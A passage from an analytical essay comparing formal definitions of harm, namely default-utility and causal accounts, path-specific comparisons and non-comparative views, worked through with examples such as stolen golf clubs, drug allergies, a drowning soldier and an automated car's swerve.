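Beckers and colleagues object that a free choice of paths lets a modeller tailor the results, and they ask for a principled way to choose. Richens and colleagues reply that statisticians face the same choice when they measure a treatment's effect along particular paths. The definition of a treatment effect doesn't specify which paths to include or which baseline treatment to use.

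The reply works for describing effects. A researcher can report that a drug lowers blood pressure by one amount directly and by another through weight loss, without deciding which is the real effect. The reply is weaker when someone wants to know whether Alice harmed Bob, because that question needs a yes or no answer, and in these cases the causal route seems to have been chosen to fit intuition about the answer.

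To test the objection, we can look for a rule that an analyst could state beforehand. The explanation for the shot suggests including a route through other people's reactions only if the agent acted for the sake of that route's effect on the person. This rule gives the expected answer in all three cases, since the shot was meant to protect Bob and neither theft was. But it makes harm depend on motive, which usually affects how much we blame someone, not how much damage they did. If a kinder thief took the same dollar to save Bob from Eve, the harm would drop from 1 to 0, although Bob's loss would be identical.

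An analyst could use total harm everywhere and say that the thief wronged Bob without leaving him worse off. That removes the choice of path, but then Alice does no harm when she steals the golf clubs either, so the objection has force. An analyst can reduce the problem by fixing the paths before calculating harm and by reporting both total harm and harm along those paths, which are 0 and 1 respectively for both the theft and the shot.

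### Causes and a default utility

Beckers and colleagues replace the default action with a default utility, *d*, a level of well-being below which an outcome counts as bad. They combine it with a formal definition of causation that Halpern developed. An action *x* rather than an alternative *x′* causes outcome *o* rather than *o′* if *x* and *o* both happened and switching to *x′* while holding some set of other variables at their actual values would produce *o′*. The cause must also contain no redundant parts.

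If the set is empty, this is ordinary but-for causation, where the outcome would not have happened but for the action. The default comparison uses only that kind. The action then harms a person if it meets two conditions:

- H1: the utility of the actual outcome is below *d*.
- H2: for some alternative, the action rather than that alternative caused the actual outcome rather than a better one.

Strict harm also requires condition H3, that the actual outcome is no better than the one the alternative would have produced with nothing held fixed.

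Preemption is no longer a problem. In one of their examples, a man dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits his body. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed him. But it didn't kill him, and if we hold that fixed and remove the heart attack, he lives. The heart attack therefore harmed him, and by the same reasoning Alice harmed Bob when she took his clubs. Nobody has to choose a path, because any set of variables that yields a better outcome when held fixed is enough to establish harm.

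H1 separates harm from a failure to benefit. If a diner in the United States leaves no tip, the waiter is worse off than he could reasonably expect, so the diner has harmed him. In a European country where nobody expects a tip, the default is the waiter's utility without one, so leaving no tip doesn't harm him. H2 is necessary because the default may be impossible to achieve. If the default is full health and an operation can offer only temporary relief, a successful operation leaves the patient below the default but doesn't harm her, because no alternative would have been better.

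### When the default action itself does damage

Beckers and colleagues use this definition in their main objection to default actions. In their example, a doctor prescribes a drug according to the guidelines, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than her original condition. If following the guidelines is the default action, the harm is zero. But a default utility doesn't have to be the utility of any particular action, so the injury counts as harm whatever the guidelines prescribe.

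Richens and colleagues reply that a zero here means only that the action is harmless compared with itself. Someone who wants to know about the drug should compare it with no treatment. They add that a default utility can itself miss harm, because it counts any action that achieves the default level as harmless, and unlike the zero for a default action, this isn't true by definition.

Both points are right, but Beckers and colleagues' approach has a practical advantage. With a default utility of survival, a death on treatment 2 automatically counts as harm, whereas with a default action somebody has to think of running the second comparison.

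The definition helps less in cases where an action injures someone but prevents a worse outcome. Beckers and colleagues describe an automated car that will hit a stationary vehicle in 8 seconds unless it swerves. Its passenger, Bob, needs 10 seconds to take control. The car steers into a safety fence and injures him, leaving him with a utility of 0.5, compared with 0 if it had hit the vehicle and 1 if he had escaped unhurt. If we hold fixed that the car didn't hit the vehicle and remove the swerve, Bob is unhurt, so the swerve harmed him. It didn't strictly harm him, because without it he would have been worse off.

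Bob claims that he could have avoided both crashes if the car had alerted him. If the model includes that option and he is right, the swerve strictly harmed him too. Beckers and colleagues don't try to settle this, but they say the definition shows exactly what Bob and the manufacturer disagree about.

By the same reasoning, if *d* is 2, both the thief and the shooter harmed Bob but neither strictly harmed him. A modeller could get different verdicts by lowering *d* to 1 for the captive, on the grounds that a painless death was the best he could expect. But the modeller would then have the same freedom in choosing *d* that Beckers and colleagues criticise in the choice of paths.

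### Putting a number on it

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, in *Quantifying Harm*, turn the definition into an amount. Where H2 holds, the harm relative to an alternative is

max{ 0, min{ d, u(o′) } − u(o) }

where *u* is utility. The harm of the action is the largest such value over all alternatives and all sets of held variables. Suppose a restaurant bill is $100, a tip of $20 is customary, and each dollar of tip is worth 0.01 to the waiter, so *d* is 0.2. A diner with only $5 in her wallet does no harm if she leaves all of it. If she leaves $1, the harm is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. With $30 in her wallet, any tip of $20 or more does no harm.

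For the two drugs, they report that treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and treatment 2 harms 20%. The default comparison with no treatment gives 0% and 10%. Counting outcomes per 100 patients in the model shows how these figures can arise. Of the 20 who die on treatment 1, 16 would have lived on treatment 2. Of the 20 who die on treatment 2, 16 would have lived on treatment 1 or untreated. The other 4 would have died whatever the doctor did, but the drug killed them before the disease could, so they count as cases of preemption.

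The gap between 16 and 20 depends on which variables the model contains. The same 4 patients also die on treatment 1, but of the disease. If the modeller adds a variable for the allergic reaction, we can hold fixed that they had no reaction, and treatment 2 would then have saved them. Treatment 1 then also harms 20%, so the definition no longer gives different results for the two drugs.

Richens and colleagues object to taking the largest value. No patient does worse on treatment 1 than without treatment, so it seems odd to say that treatment 1 harms 16 in 100. Doctors would usually call it less effective for those 16 patients, not harmful. Changing *d* doesn't help, since the same 16 patients count as harmed at any level where death is a harm.

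Choosing the default utility can also reverse a decision, just as choosing the default action can. In another example from *Quantifying Harm*, medication keeps a patient stable at a utility of 0.5, and surgery either cures her (1) or, with a small probability *p*, kills her (0). Let *p* be 0.1:

| Default utility | Expected harm of medication | Expected harm of surgery | Less harmful choice |
|---|---|---|---|
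| 1 (full health) | 0.45 | 0.05 | surgery |
| 0.5 (her usual state on medication) | 0 | 0.05 | medication |

The paper gives 0.5 and *p* for the first row. But by its own formula, medication does harm only when surgery would have worked, which gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and a death in surgery loses her only the 0.5 that medication would have provided. Both calculations lead to the same choice between medication and surgery.

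Beckers and colleagues also depart from the simple averaging and adding in earlier sections. They allow a range of utilities that count as neither harm nor benefit, such as those of tips that are neither stingy nor generous. Benefit minus harm then no longer always equals the gain in expected utility. When adding up harm across people, they propose a penalty if an identifiable group suffers much more than average.

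They also give small probabilities less weight. In their example, cars kill their drivers on one trip in a million at the speed limit and one in two million at 80% of it, and drivers still prefer the faster car. Treating such small risks as zero matches that preference, but it is doubtful that a manufacturer should do the same, since over a billion trips the faster cars would kill about 500 more people.

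### The drowning soldier and other counterexamples

Richens and colleagues argue that causing a bad outcome, in Halpern's sense of "cause", isn't sufficient for harm. They describe a soldier drowning while his officer stands on the bank. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer tries to rescue him, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays where he is, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier.

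The officer could not have saved the soldier. But the first sharpshooter didn't fire, and if we hold that fixed and let the officer attempt the rescue, the second sharpshooter doesn't fire either and the soldier lives. By H1 and H2, the officer therefore harmed him. H3 doesn't rule this out, because the soldier would also have died after a rescue attempt. The default comparison assigns the officer zero harm if it lets the change in his action take effect along every causal path.

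Beckers and colleagues accept a similar result in the appendix to their 2022 paper. If someone must choose which of two children lives, either choice counts as strict harm, because we can hold fixed that the chosen child lives and then switch the choice, so that both live.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2024) return to the problem in the journal version of *A Causal Analysis of Harm*. In their simpler variant, two soldiers await an officer's order to shoot, but one is a spy who will shoot only if no order comes, so the victim dies whatever the officer does. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern agree that calling the officer a cause of death sounds far less plausible if he gives no order than if he gives one. They reply that this is a known problem for theories of causation in general, and that researchers often address it by adding norms about what people should do. They then set it aside.

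That fairly describes the state of research on causation, but it doesn't answer the counterexample, because Beckers and colleagues' definition of harm depends on the theory of causation that has the problem. The counterexample is also partly a problem for Richens and colleagues. If an analyst excluded the route through the first sharpshooter, the path-specific harm of the officer's choice would be 1. They dismiss that comparison because it is intuitively not the one of interest, a kind of reason Beckers and colleagues distrust.

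Another counterexample extends the golf-club case. Alice keeps her clubs, as she is entitled to, not knowing that Eve plans to rob Bob and wouldn't dare if he were holding a club. Eve robs him. Bob's outcome scores 0 if Eve robs him, 1 if he has no clubs and she leaves him alone, and 2 if he has the clubs and she leaves him alone. Eve harms him only if *d* is above 0, so suppose it is 1. Eve's harm is then 1 − 0 = 1, and Alice's is the same, min{1, 2} − 0 = 1. If Alice's default action is instead to keep her own clubs, she does no harm.

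A modeller could fix this case by setting a different *d* for each person's action, with a lower one for Alice because she owed Bob nothing. But this requires working out what Alice owed Bob, which is also how one chooses a default action.

A different problem arises when someone else reimburses the victim of a theft. Bob has $1. Alice steals $50 from him through his credit card, and Eve takes pity on him and gives him $50, so he ends up with the $1 he started with. If *d* is $1, H1 fails and Alice's theft does not count as harm. To count it as a harm of $50, the modeller must set *d* to at least $51, which is more than Bob ever expected to have, and *d* would have to rise with the amount stolen.

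Richens and colleagues' ordinary comparison gives a harm of zero, because Eve wouldn't have paid Bob if Alice hadn't stolen from him. They get $50 by excluding the effect of the theft that runs through Eve. Ending the comparison before Eve's gift also gives $50 under either definition, without requiring anyone to choose a path or an inflated default utility.

The definition can also be hard to compute. To check H2, a program may have to try every alternative action with every set of variables held fixed. With 20 other variables, each alternative has more than a million such sets. Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that the problem is intractable in general, but they expect most models of harm to have few variables with few values. Richens and colleagues doubt this because even their small model of aripiprazole has a continuous range of doses and outcomes.

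Beckers and colleagues note that but-for causation is much easier to check and often suffices, but using it alone leaves the problem of preemption unsolved. Bellot and colleagues use a similar test to quantify the causal account. Their "causal harm gap" is the probability that people who had a harmless outcome under a baseline decision would have had a harmful one under another. For treatment 2 compared with no treatment, the gap is 0.2, because one in five patients who live untreated is allergic. The calculation holds nothing else fixed and excludes patients who die untreated, so it misses those whom the drug kills before the disease can.

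Despite these problems, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) restates the default-utility definition, without H3, as a way to write harm into the safety specification of an AI system.

### Accounts that compare with the past, or with nothing

Several philosophers define harm without asking what would otherwise have happened. Hanser's event-based account, described in the opening section, does this in its basic form, which counts a person's loss of a basic good as a level-1 harm. If something prevents her from gaining such a good, she suffers a level-2 harm, and higher levels are defined in the same way. Preemption causes no trouble at level 1, because Bob's loss of his clubs is a harm even though Eve was waiting.

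As Richens and colleagues object, the account doesn't attribute the loss to anyone. The higher levels also bring back the comparison with what would otherwise have happened, which the basic form avoids, because showing that something prevented a gain normally requires showing that the gain would have come without it.

*Harming as Causing Harm* (Elizabeth Harman, 2009) offers a non-comparative account, on which an action harms another person if it makes them suffer, fall ill, become disabled or die. This account works where no comparison seems possible. Suppose parents knowingly conceive a child who will have a painful disease, and they would have had a different child if they had waited. Waiting would not have made this child better off, since she would not have existed, but her parents may still have caused her pain.

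Richens and colleagues object that someone who steals half of a lottery winner's jackpot has arguably harmed her, even though owning the other half isn't a bad state. This shows that Harman's condition is incomplete rather than false, because it is offered as a sufficient condition for harm, not a necessary one. A more serious problem for measurement is that a list of bad states doesn't specify how much harm was done. Harman's condition also needs a theory of causation, and Richens and colleagues point out that formal theories of causation themselves rely on counterfactuals.

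Zhou (2024), in *What it means for an event to harm*, defends the view that an event harms a person if it causes her to be worse off than before. Unlike the plain historical view in the opening section, this view depends on what caused the decline. On this view, treatment 1 would harm nobody, since the disease causes those deaths, and treatment 2 would harm 20 patients in 100.

It also handles the ordinary golf-club case without a default. Alice's decision to keep her clubs leaves Bob as he was, so it doesn't harm him. The view has difficulty with people who were about to improve. If someone intercepts a cure on its way to a sick patient and she stays as ill as before, she is no worse off than she was, although the interception may have deprived her of decades of health. Zhou argues that the view survives objections that others have thought fatal. He relies on common-sense judgments about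 causes rather than a theory of causation. This keeps the view independent of disputes like the one over the drowning soldier, but nobody can compute harm with it until they add such a theory.

### What each definition would need for a sequence of decisions

The earlier examples of the drug that causes dependence and the careless prescription let us compare these definitions over time. In the default-utility rows below, utility is total reward in the drug example and final health in the prescription example. The historical row counts each fall in well-being that the agent's actions cause, and assumes that the drug patient started with a well-being of 0.

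| Measure | Starts the drug, then continues | Starts the drug, then stops | Operation, then prescription | Prescription, then operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default utility set to the best available result (8 for the drug, 10 for the operation) | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Default utility of 7 in both examples | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Worse off than before | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The definition in the top row avoids the mistakes of every method in the earlier table, but only because *d* is so high that the measure becomes the loss relative to the best course available, so minimising it is the same as maximising utility. With a lower *d*, it misses harm to anyone who still ends up at an acceptable level. Using a default utility in a sequential decision problem requires deciding whether it applies to each step or to the whole course, and then searching through the alternatives. With two options at each of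 20 steps, there are more than a million action sequences to search, even before considering any held variables.

To measure path-specific harm, an analyst must choose a default for every state and decide at every step which routes to count, including routes through the agent's own later actions. Carelessly excluding a route can hide harm. In the doctor's case, if the analyst excludes the route through dependence, the default course starts with no drug but still leaves the patient dependent in the second period, which gives her 0 + 2 = 2 instead of 8. Starting and continuing the drug gives her 7, so it appears to do no harm.

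Zhou's view is easy to apply step by step once someone specifies a test of causation and how far back "before" extends. It identifies the careless prescription as harmful whichever order the treatments come in. But it misses the harm of the drug, because the patient's well-being never falls and only fails to reach the 8 she would have had.

Hanser's basic level requires only a record of the person's goods over time, so it could flag losses for someone to investigate, but it can't guide an agent that has to know which losses its own actions would cause. Detecting the drug's harm would require the next level, and therefore an estimate of what the patient would have gained without the drug. Harman's condition could count dependence as a bad state from the moment it begins, but a doctor would still need a scale for how bad dependence is to weigh it against the relief the drug provides.
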